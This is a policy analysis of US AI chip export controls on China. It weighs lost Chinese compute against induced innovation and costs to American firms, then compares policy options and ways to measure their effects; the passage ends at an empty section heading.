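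By Epoch AI's measure, Huawei's new Ascend 950 is weaker than the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025. The 950 counts as half an H100 and the 910C as about three quarters. The 910C has two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many reportedly made by TSMC. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced the pieces to about 400 square millimetres each, probably because too few of the larger ones would have worked. Huawei thus lost some performance by moving production to China, although the 950 can use low-precision number formats that the 910C can't.

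The same problem complicates the evidence from Huawei's Horinger data centre. According to Epoch AI, its capacity grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Epoch AI's November 2026 report put it at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. But Epoch AI thinks Horinger runs on the 910C and the older 910B, and TSMC made many of the processors for both. Horinger is therefore better evidence that Huawei can build and run a large system than that Chinese factories can make the chips for one. A building due in early 2028 should use the Ascend 950. Epoch AI projects that it will need about 70% more power per H100-equivalent than the buildings in use now.

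### Many orders, too little memory

Huawei's growth has relied on foreign parts that it can no longer easily buy. It evaded the controls by buying about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, another Chinese company. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, before American controls ended those sales. Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks in December, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

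Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. It estimates that about 510,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips contain stockpiled or smuggled memory, and that these chips provide about two fifths of the year's computing power. Only 240,000 contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

Extra orders do little to raise output while manufacturers are short of memory. Suppose customers want 3 million Chinese AI chips and manufacturers have memory for 1.5 million. If a ban on Nvidia raises demand to 4 million, manufacturers still make 1.5 million. They can charge more and invest the profit, but new factories need machines, which the equipment controls restrict. More memory would raise output at once. In Epoch AI's model, smuggling ten times as much memory as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers would raise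 Huawei's output in 2028 from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million.

The controls on chips and on equipment therefore have opposite effects on Chinese chipmakers. Restricting only finished chips would have been the surest way to build up a rival to Nvidia, because it would have shut out Huawei's strongest competitor while letting Huawei order processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. If Washington had restricted only equipment, memory and foreign manufacturing, Chinese designers would have had few good chips to sell, and Nvidia would probably have kept most of its Chinese customers.

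The November 2026 rule restricted rented compute, which gave Chinese labs more reason to buy Chinese chips, but it also tightened the rules for the factories that make and package those chips. Shares in four Chinese chip designers, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads, fell after the announcement, and the first three reached their lowest prices since listing, according to Yicai Global. Investors apparently thought that reduced access to factories would hurt the designers more than the extra demand would help them, though other news may also have affected the shares.

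### Chinese machines and new designs

The equipment controls also create customers for Chinese toolmakers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese suppliers had 10–15% of China's chipmaking equipment market before the controls tightened. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. It reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip.

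Most of these gains probably come from machines for older kinds of chips. For AI chips, the hardest machines to replace are the ones that print the circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips fits 224 million. Chinese scientists have reportedly built a prototype of the most advanced kind of printing machine, using some components from older Dutch machines, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have such machines in production until after 2030.

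Foreign chipmaking machines still reach China in large numbers. Feith (2026) complained to a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that China kept buying them from Japanese and Dutch suppliers and from the overseas operations of American ones. These machines let Chinese factories expand faster but take sales from Chinese toolmakers. SMIC's capacity for advanced chips was on course to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Analysts think 20,000 wafers a month could be enough for several million AI chips a year, which is another sign that memory is the tighter limit.

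China is quickly building its own memory industry. It made almost no high-bandwidth memory in 2025. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase its wafer starts for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

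Shortages have also changed Huawei's designs. It made one version of its new chip, the 950PR, with the slower memory and aimed it at reading users' requests, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. It reserves the scarce fast memory for the 950DT. For the longer term, Huawei is working on a method it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area without better printing machines. Many of the tools for bonding the layers fall outside the American controls. At Besi, a leading maker of such tools, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

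LogicFolding looks like induced innovation, and the controls probably explain much of it. Huawei says the method increased the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%. But Huawei doesn't plan to use it in an AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack circuits in 2028 with transistors that are already much denser. LogicFolding may reduce what Huawei loses from the controls, but there is no sign yet that it will take Huawei further than unrestricted access to TSMC would have.

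### How much would have happened anyway?

Beijing has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the chip programme it began in 2014 and 2015. The goal was for Chinese chips to meet 70% of domestic demand by the end of 2025. They met about 30%, according to CSIS.

CSIS nevertheless argues that the controls "clearly accelerated" the drive for self-reliance, and that this was their principal effect. It says Beijing had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but they preferred better foreign ones. The controls gave them their own reason to switch, because they could lose any foreign supplier next. The equipment figures fit this account. Seven years of subsidies before 2022 had achieved little, but the Chinese share then more than doubled within a few years.

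But CSIS has no comparison group, and it acknowledges that comprehensive localisation data are not available. Beijing was also issuing orders to buy Chinese. In 2024 it reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. After years of public investment, some Chinese suppliers had probably become good enough to win customers anyway. The switch to Chinese chips also went furthest in older chips, which the controls mostly did not cover. If the controls caused that part of the switch, they did so through fear of future restrictions.

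An essay published by the Asia Society argues that the acceleration "is not what it appears", and that the controls forced Chinese firms to use inferior products during a critical period but did not create Beijing's ambition. SMIC's most advanced process reportedly costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips. On this view, a Chinese lab having to buy from Huawei is evidence that the controls are working.

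CSIS looks mainly at who supplies Chinese buyers, while the Asia Society essay looks mainly at what those buyers get. If a market has 30 Chinese chips and 70 foreign ones and the controls remove 40 of the foreign ones, the Chinese share rises from 30% to 50% without anyone making another chip. The essay is right that market share can hide this kind of loss. But today's high costs and low yields don't show how fast SMIC is improving, or whether it would have improved more slowly with fewer orders.

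Feith told the senators that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. China can clearly localise an industry without them. But in chips, subsidies had fallen far short while foreign products were freely available, so customers' fear of losing their suppliers may have mattered more there.

The controls affected chip designers differently from factories. Biren announced its BR100 in 2022 with a 16-bit speed slightly above the H100's on paper, but the controls kept the company from having the chip made at TSMC, and it never produced many. Four years later, Huawei's newest chip has half the H100's speed. With open access to TSMC, Chinese designers would probably be selling better chips today, and SMIC would have had fewer orders and less practice. The evidence supports a limited version of the CSIS argument.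 The controls moved work from foreign factories to Chinese ones and got Chinese customers to accept domestically made chips sooner, but those chips are worse and scarcer than they would otherwise have been.

### What followed the H200 decision

When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s in China, supporters of such sales expected them to take customers away from Huawei and slow its progress. But by mid-January, before any chips had arrived, Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases and buy Chinese chips, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Feith noted that China had received no H200s by April. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that deliveries were still negligible, although more buyers had American licences.

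The first Nvidia H200 shipments to China went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to James in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Washington was not the main obstacle by then. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

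Nvidia nevertheless stopped its shipments by mid-November, without explaining why. If an H200 costs at least as much as an H100, the $2.4 billion worth of H200s it had sold amounted to fewer than 100,000 chips, with less total computing power than the chips Huawei produces in six weeks. So nobody has yet seen what unrestricted H200 sales would do to Chinese chipmakers. The episode does show that Beijing can protect their market by itself. American chip controls now affect demand for Huawei's chips less than they did in 2022, although Beijing might not have become so protective if Washington had never imposed them.

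IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) predicted that Beijing would keep up demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington did. It also argued that H200s would add to China's compute without displacing Chinese chips, because Huawei could not meet demand. That is probably right for now, given the long waits for Chinese chips. The Asia Society essay adds that imports could even help Huawei abroad by freeing some of its scarce chips for export.

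The argument will get weaker as Chinese production grows. If customers want 3 million chips and Chinese companies can make only 1.5 million, a million imported chips take no sales from those companies. If they could make 3 million, the same imports would take a third of their sales, unless Beijing blocked them. CFR calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese memory makers expect to be producing in volume by then, and they are deciding now how much to build, partly based on whether they think Nvidia will return.

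Imports could also slow the development of Huawei's software before they affect its sales. A lab that can buy H200s has less reason to spend months finding faults in Huawei's system, and reports from expert users like DeepSeek help Huawei most. IFP responds that Chinese labs will support Huawei's software anyway, voluntarily or because Beijing makes them, and that better software is of little use while Huawei has so few chips to run it on.

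## How should the side effects be weighed against the aim?

Lost compute hurts China soon after a control takes effect, while China's main potential gain, a stronger chip industry, takes years to build. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about the controls because one expects AI to decide the balance of power by 2030 and the other after 2040. The controls also reduce American companies' sales, though the evidence that they have reduced American innovation much is weak.

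### Putting the effects on one scale

Capability lag can serve as a common unit. For each year t after a decision, let

- D be the months by which lost compute sets the rival back
- I be the months the rival gains from innovation that the controls caused
- H be the months the leader loses because its own companies innovate less

All three are differences from what would have happened without the controls. If w(t) is the weight that someone gives to a lead in year t, the net effect is

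Σ w(t) × [D(t) − I(t) − H(t)].

Suppose that in the second year of the controls, lost compute sets Chinese labs back ten months, the efficient methods they find in response recover a month and a half, and lost sales slow American companies by half a month. The controls then add eight months to China's lag. By the tenth year, lost compute might set Chinese labs back only six months, while the chip industry and methods that the controls encouraged move them forward nine months and lost sales slow American companies by one month. The controls then reduce China's lag by four months.

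Evaluators' estimates of the lag already include all three effects, because they compare actual Chinese and American models. Subtracting DeepSeek's efficiency gains from the measured lag of four to eight months would count those gains twice. The controls did not cause the whole lag, since Chinese companies would have had less money for chips than American ones even without them.

Nobody has yet estimated every term in this comparison. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that there is no systematic evidence comparing the economic losses with the gains in national security. The lag also doesn't capture some effects. For example, a training method that Chinese labs publish may leave the lag unchanged while helping a small developer elsewhere reach a dangerous capability sooner.

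### A worked case

As an invented example, suppose a set of controls makes China's lag eight months longer than it would otherwise be in each of the first four years, has no effect in the fifth, and makes the lag four months shorter in each of years six to twenty. A month-year is one month of lag that lasts a year. If every year counts equally, the controls gain 4 × 8 = 32 month-years and lose 15 × 4 = 60, a net loss of 28.

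Now suppose that a lead matters less the later it comes, with weights that halve every three years:

w(t) = 2^(−t/3).

A lead in year three then counts half as much as a lead today, and a lead in year six counts a quarter as much. The same controls produce a net gain of about 14.

| Years | Change in lag | Total, equal weights | Total, weights halving every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | +8 months | +32 | +18.6 |
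| 5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 6–20 | −4 months | −60 | −4.7 |
| All | | −28 | +13.9 |

The main reason to give early years more weight is the belief that AI may soon become decisive, giving whoever leads at that point a lasting advantage. If the chance of this is the same in every year until it happens, the weights fall by that percentage each year. Weights that halve every three years correspond to a chance of about 21% a year. In this case the controls break even at about 6% a year, when the weights take 11 years to halve, and are better than no controls if the chance is higher.

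How much the later loss matters depends on how much weight people give to later years. If every year counts equally, the controls do net harm if they reduce the lag by more than about two months in each of the later years. If the weights halve every three years, the reduction would have to be nearly 16 months.

ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from an American law and economics centre, argues that this disagreement about timing is the most important one in the debate. It contrasts the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Ben Thompson, a technology analyst. Amodei said in early 2025 that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, while Thompson thinks the controls mainly encourage future competitors. Nathan Lambert, allowing for the incentives of AI executives, guessed that such AI would arrive in 2030 or a little later.

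Counting 2027 as year one, the controls in the worked case add eight months to the lead if the decisive moment comes in 2030, but subtract four months if it comes in 2032. Few forecasters would claim to know the date to within two years. The exact date would matter less in a gradual transition, because a lead would then matter over many years.

### What the next change would do

Washington can tighten, loosen or redesign the controls, but it can't undo what has happened since 2022. An overall verdict on the controls so far can therefore be a poor guide to the next decision, which depends on how much the side effects and progress toward the aim would change from now on.

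In December 2026 the most immediate decision was in Congress. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is one generation newer than the H200. Washington already blocks such sales, so the ban would take away little that Chinese companies can legally buy today. It would mainly stop the president from approving Blackwell chips as he approved the H200.

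Other proposals would change more. The Chip Security Act would require stronger tracking of advanced chips, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, so effective tracking could deny China a lot of compute.

The November 2026 rule on rented compute shows how the effects of one change to the controls can differ from the average. If it ended all foreign renting, Chinese companies would have about a third less compute at the end of 2027 than the Institute for Progress had expected. The rule also gives them more reason to order Chinese chips, but Chinese chipmakers lacked the memory to fill the orders they already had. For the first year or two, the rule therefore probably takes away much more compute than any extra chip production adds. That could change as Chinese memory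 factories expand.

New controls also take time to work. Companies need perhaps six to twelve months to buy and install chips, and another six to eighteen to develop a model with them. A limit on chips therefore takes one to two and a half years to affect new models, but less time to affect how many users a company can serve. New limits on chipmaking machines would probably start to affect chip production in the late 2020s, and AI systems a year or two after that.

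These delays support part of the argument in *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. The post argues that if AI becomes decisive soon, chip policy will come too late to help, and if AI takes a long time to become decisive, countries will win by getting more benefit from it. The first claim is convincing for new factories and equipment controls, but much less so for limits on chips. After discussion with readers, the author added that chip export controls probably would matter.

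### What the controls cost American companies

The best-known estimate of the cost to the United States is $130 billion in lost market value. Crosignani and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had added to the Entity List or two similar lists. They examined 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, affecting 156 suppliers. For each event, they compared the supplier's share price with the price predicted from wider market movements, from 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after it. The shares fell by about 2.5% more than predicted, an average loss of $857 million per supplier.

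The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, perhaps because those customers might resell the goods or be listed next. Compared with similar exporters, they ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China. Over the next three years, they found no significant number of replacement customers in the United States or allied countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell, and banks tightened lending to them, but their capital spending did not fall significantly.

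Some commentators have misdescribed the $130 billion. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* attributes it to the chip controls of 7 October 2022, and *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, also presents it as the cost of the new controls. The figure is the sum of investors' reactions to 12 years of listings in several industries. It estimates all the future profits that the suppliers would lose, so it can't be compared with a single year's sales, and it does not measure innovation. An index of large chip companies did fall 8% after the October 2022 announcement, but it later recovered.

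Critics worry most that lost sales will reduce research. A chip company spends billions on research and factories before it sells anything, so each lost customer leaves fewer sales to cover those costs. If the company then cuts research, its next chip is less competitive and it loses more sales. CSIS calls this worst case a "death spiral". The worry is reasonable because China is a large market. It bought 31.4% of the world's semiconductors in 2022, over half of them from American companies.

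So far, the research spending of large chip companies shows no such spiral. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading companies and used what their managers told investors to classify them as affected or unaffected by the controls. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls spent 68% more on research in the following two years than in the previous two, while unaffected companies spent 27% more. After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, research spending rose by about 30% in both groups, and patent filings rose by 21% in the affected group and 12% in the other. It was too early to count patents for the 2022 controls.

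These results can't show that the controls were harmless, because the AI boom began within weeks of them and the companies that lost Chinese sales in 2022 mostly sold AI chips or the machines and memory for them. Without the controls, they might have increased research by even more. But the boom clearly outweighed whatever they lost. ICLE cites a similar finding by SemiAnalysis that other customers made up for the equipment makers' lost Chinese sales within a few quarters.

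The most alarming forecast is for a policy that Washington has not adopted. In *Decoupling Risks*, a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, Long (2025) calculates what would happen if American companies lost the whole Chinese chip market. They would lose $77 billion in the first year, equal to their 2024 sales there. Long assumes that they would keep spending 17.7% of revenue on research, so research spending would fall by about $14 billion, or 24%. Her scenario for the Entity List assumes that they would lose only a tenth of their Chinese sales, which would reduce revenue by $7.7 billion and research spending by a little over $1 billion.

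If American chip technology advances in proportion to research spending, Long's figures suggest that the Entity List scenario slows it by about nine days a year and a complete break by nearly three months a year. Even nine days a year would add up to three months after a decade. But these estimates probably overstate the loss, because additional research usually brings diminishing returns and companies can sell scarce AI chips to other buyers. Ma, Wang and Zhu, whose model allows for some of these adjustments, found hardly any change in American electronics technology.

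### Allied companies and Chinese retaliation

American restrictions can also move sales to companies in allied countries. Bonnet and colleagues attribute to the American controls about $11.45 billion a year in extra sales of chipmaking equipment to China by other countries. European exports rose by 139% and Japanese exports by 65%. These sales helped allied companies, but they also gave Chinese factories many of the machines they needed. Crosignani and colleagues similarly found that foreign companies supplying the listed Chinese firms earned more after the listings.

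American equipment exports did not change significantly in Bonnet and colleagues' data. American chip exports fell about as much as they would under an export tax of 4% to 7%, far below the taxes in Ma, Wang and Zhu's model. The estimate is low partly because it is an average that includes many chips the controls don't restrict. The customs data also omit much of Nvidia's loss, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Taiwan was the only other exporter in the study whose sales of chips and equipment to China fell.

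China has retaliated as well. In May 2023 it barred some of its companies from buying chips from the American memory maker Micron. CSIS suggests the ban probably contributed to a 49% fall in Micron's revenue that fiscal year, but it came only about three months before the year ended, after memory prices had collapsed. China also let a deadline pass without approving Intel's purchase of the Israeli company Tower Semiconductor, which ended the deal.

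China's restrictions on mineral exports may do more harm. In July 2023 it announced limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in electronics. China produces 90% of the world's gallium and 60% of its germanium. Limits on graphite followed in October. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes these steps as part of a cycle of retaliation that the chip controls set off. The chip controls can't explain all of the retaliation, since China limited rare-earth exports in April 2025 in response to American tariffs.

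### The case for strict denial

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the strongest case for keeping advanced chips from China. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so it gives most weight to the next few years. It wants Washington to stop chip smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, tighten equipment controls, and prevent Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models. It argues that these measures might give American labs a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

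Anthropic answers the induced-innovation argument by saying that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but can't replace it, and that labs need compute to find better methods, so a lead in chips becomes a lead in methods. It adds that Beijing's large chip programmes began before the controls. On this view, D is large and I is small in the sum above.

Another argument for a longer lead is that it could leave time for safety testing and regulation. When a rival is only a few months behind, companies may release models without enough testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate them. A longer lead helps only if the leading American companies use the time for safety, and they may not, because they also compete with one another.

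The forecast of 12 to 24 months is hard to test, because it assumes that Washington can close several routes it has so far failed to close. Anthropic has also described the role of compute in different ways. In May 2026 it wrote that most past gains in capability had come from simply using more compute. In December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth. Both can be true, since they describe different periods and finding better algorithms takes compute. But if methods matter more than they used to, restricting chips will protect a lead only as long as the methods don't spread.

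Anthropic has a commercial interest in strict controls. It competes with Chinese labs that sell cheaper models, and it needs many of the chips that Chinese companies would otherwise buy. Tarun Chhabra, who heads its national security policy, previously coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the 2028 date against forecasts from people with less at stake.

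### The case for selling older chips

Some people support letting China buy chips that are a generation or more behind the best. They argue that American labs would still have better chips, while Chinese developers would keep writing for Nvidia's software and Huawei would lose income and practice. The sales would also pay for American research. Washington could still threaten to cut off supply in a crisis, which it can't do to a country that makes its own chips.

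Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of this position. In April he said conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia would have earned billions from the policy, and AsiaOne reported that Washington eased its H200 rules after Huang had lobbied for months. The US government also stood to gain, though less, from a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

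In the sum, these sales give up some of D now to reduce I later, and they also reduce H. This is a good trade only if the imported chips replace Chinese ones. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, cites reports that Chinese officials told labs to run their models on Chinese chips while considering H200s for advanced research. Under that policy, labs use American chips for the work that Chinese chips do badly, and Huawei keeps the rest of the market.

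Lasting dependence is also unlikely because Beijing has tried for decades to avoid it. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent indefinitely "isn't realistic". The threat to cut off supply also becomes less effective over time, because a buyer who takes it seriously will look for another supplier. Still, sales that delayed Huawei's software by two or three years could be worthwhile even if China eventually became independent.

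That version requires Beijing to let the chips in, and Beijing admitted few H200s. Nvidia may also be changing its approach. On the day it announced the end of H200 shipments, it set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy.

### The case for putting equipment first

According to ICLE, Thompson would drop the controls on finished chips and strengthen those on chipmaking machines. The two controls would then no longer work against each other, because Huawei would have to compete with Nvidia while its manufacturers still struggled to get better tools.

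Thompson also argues that the policy would make a war over Taiwan less likely. Chinese companies that can buy chips from TSMC would lose their supply if fighting destroyed its factories. If the controls cut them off, they have less to lose. ICLE warns that it may be impossible to restore China's dependence once it makes equivalent chips itself. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because Beijing's decisions about Taiwan depend on much more than chips. But a war would do so much damage that even a small change in its probability could outweigh several months of AI progress.

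The drawback of controlling only equipment is that China would get far more compute in the next few years. Suppose that equipment controls alone add one month to China's lag in each of years one to four, nothing in year five and three months in each of years six to twenty. If every year counts equally, they add 49 month-years of lag in total, while the controls in the worked case reduce it by 28. If the weight given to each year halves every three years, equipment controls alone add only about 6 month-years, compared with 14 for the controls in the worked case.

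Equipment controls alone overtake the original controls when the weights take about five years to halve. Someone whose weights halve every eight years would therefore prefer the original controls to none, but would prefer equipment controls alone to either.

Equipment controls depend heavily on allies. American companies produce only 41% of the value of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to American Action Forum, while European and Japanese companies produce 24% each. Persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow the October 2022 rule took months, and CEPA notes that Chinese companies used the time to stockpile machines. The MATCH Act, another bill before Congress, would press allies to adopt similar limits and extend American authority over foreign machines that use American technology. That might work, or it might anger the governments whose help Washington needs.

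Some people who put equipment controls first would still keep the other controls. James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that equipment controls were the most important way to prevent China from building a competitive AI chip industry. But he also thinks that limits on chips are working, despite the smuggling. Using both denies China more compute now but leaves Huawei a protected market.

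### The case for minimal controls

Long concludes that Washington should keep semiconductor controls to a minimum. American companies lose sales immediately, while the benefits depend on enforcement, allied cooperation and a forecast about AI being right. If other suppliers take over the sales, the United States loses the revenue without denying China much. In Long's model of a complete break, South Korean companies gain $21 billion of the lost sales, European companies $15 billion and Chinese companies $9 billion.

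Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that treating American chips as a permanent choke point is outdated, partly because growing demand makes the controls hard to enforce. If AI's effects come mainly from gradual use across the economy, delaying China's best model by a few months may achieve little. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability.

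Chinese state media make a similar case. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) cites Chinese experts who expect American pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips. Anthropic suspects that officials and state media say such things to influence American policy, and notes that executives at Chinese labs complain about shortages instead. Both kinds of statement can be true, because a shortage can hurt Chinese labs while helping Chinese chipmakers.

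Long's argument is strongest for ordinary chips, which many countries make and which bring American companies most of their Chinese revenue. It is much weaker for frontier AI chips, because few foreign suppliers can offer substitutes, other customers want all that Nvidia can make, and a rough estimate suggests that the controls have cut Chinese compute by about a third. A government could therefore accept Long's advice for most of the industry and still restrict the best AI chips.

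### What lifting the controls would not undo

If the controls turn out to be a mistake, Washington can't fully correct it by lifting them. In the tenth year of the first example, lost compute sets China back six months, induced innovation moves it forward nine, and the controls set the United States back one, so the American lead is four months smaller. If Washington then lifts the controls, China recovers its six months. The United States might recover its one month, and renewed competition from Nvidia might reduce China's gain from induced innovation to eight months. The American lead would then be eight months smaller than if Washington had never imposed the controls.

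Lifting the controls would therefore make things worse, even though the United States would have done better never to impose them. A government deciding whether to impose a new control should count the later losses in full, because it may not be able to avoid them later, but one that already has the control should ignore the gains China would keep even if the control were lifted.

The H200 episode suggests such lasting effects are real. AsiaOne reported that several of China's largest internet companies had received only about 10,000 of the chips each because Beijing held back imports that Washington now allowed.

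Chip sales are also hard to reverse, so loosening the controls as an experiment carries lasting risks. A chip that reaches China keeps working for years after the rules tighten again, and if a lab uses it to train an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. But a batch of chips becomes obsolete within several years, while a competitive chip industry can last for decades. The sooner people expect AI to become decisive, the more they should worry about chip sales relative to the growth of China's chip industry.

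Frequent policy changes can combine the disadvantages of loose and strict controls. Chinese companies can stock up while the rules are loose, and each new restriction gives them more evidence that American supply is unreliable. Chatham House describes the record of the last two administrations as "the worst of both worlds", because companies in the supply chain can't plan around it. But ICLE recommends flexible controls that the government reviews regularly, since a fixed limit on chip performance soon becomes outdated. Washington could partly reconcile flexibility with predictability by announcing in advance when it will review the limits and what evidence would lead it to change them.

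## What evidence would settle the dispute?

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to estimate how Chinese labs and chipmakers would have done without the controls. No study of the chip controls has done this convincingly. The restriction on rented compute that took effect in November 2026 offers the best chance so far, because some Chinese labs will lose much more from it than others. But China has so few leading labs that only a large effect would stand out from the ordinary differences between them.

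### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The controls apply to all of China, so researchers can't compare affected Chinese labs with exempt ones. The 2007 rule on goods with military uses was easier to study because the Bureau of Industry and Security had first published a draft, and Liu and colleagues could use the goods it later dropped as a comparison group. The bureau issued the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 as "interim final" rules, which it can enforce before the public has finished commenting. It did so partly to prevent stockpiling, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That choice also left researchers without a list of chips that were proposed for control and then dropped.

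Buyers had some warning of the rules. The bureau told GAO that the national security adviser's September 2022 speech previewed the October rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the November 2026 rule before its release. Labs that expect a shortage may buy chips or change their research plans early. A comparison that starts on the day of the rule then counts part of their response as normal behaviour and understates the rule's effect.

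Smuggling makes it hard to know how severe the shortage was. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled. If China's other chips came to 1.3 million, the total could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 million. Smuggling alone could therefore make any estimate of how much China achieves with each chip wrong by a factor of 1.8.

The efficiency trend is no clearer. Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for past progress runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Compounded over two years, the low and high rates give results that differ almost ninefold, so a moderate effect of the controls could easily go unnoticed.

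### What patents, single models and benchmark gaps leave open

A rise in Chinese patents would not settle the dispute, because critics would call it induced innovation and defenders would say that firms were reinventing goods they used to import. Some writers also count the wrong firms' patents. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that doubts the controls can preserve a lasting advantage, cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies as a sign that the controls strengthened the companies they affected. The description matches CSIS's study, in which the companies were mostly suppliers that had lost sales to China, so their patents don't measure Chinese innovation.

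A single impressive Chinese model is weak evidence about the effect of export controls because people notice only the labs that succeed. Suppose the controls have no effect, and 20 Chinese labs each have an independent 5% chance of producing an unusually efficient model in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so such a model would still appear in most years.

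The benchmark gap between American and Chinese models already reflects any induced innovation. A lag of seven months could therefore mean that the controls set China back ten months and induced innovation made up three, or that the lag would have been seven months without the controls. The lead is also difficult to measure, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists measuring it among the open research questions for a US national AI project.

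### Comparing labs

Researchers could measure the efficiency of each model as

E = (compute a fixed reference method would need to match the model) / (compute the developer used).

Researchers could then compare how quickly E grew before and after an export rule in Chinese labs, leading American labs, and labs outside China that have little compute, such as Mistral and Ai2. The last group matters because it is short of money but free to buy Nvidia's best chips. If Chinese labs sped up relative to leading American labs but not relative to Mistral and Ai2, an ordinary lack of compute would be enough to explain it. If they sped up relative to both groups, the controls would be a more likely cause.

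This test requires the training compute of every model, including experiments and any distillation, and scores on tests that developers can't train for. It also requires data from before the controls, which newer labs such as DeepSeek don't have. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by using the October 2023 rule as the starting point, since labs could still buy the H800 until then.

Comparing labs within China would hold more constant, because they share a government, a labour market and a language. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, while other labs have had less access to foreign data centres. Critics of the controls should expect the labs with less access to improve their efficiency faster, whereas defenders should expect the labs with more access to improve at least as fast, because those labs can run more experiments.

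Labs with better access to chips usually also have more money and staff, so researchers would have to follow each lab as its access changed. They should also distinguish several levels of access, because theory suggests that a mild shortage can encourage efficiency research while a severe one discourages it. Chinese labs read one another's papers, so a method that one lab finds when short of chips soon helps the others, which would make the measured difference between labs smaller than the true effect.

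### How large an effect so few labs could reveal

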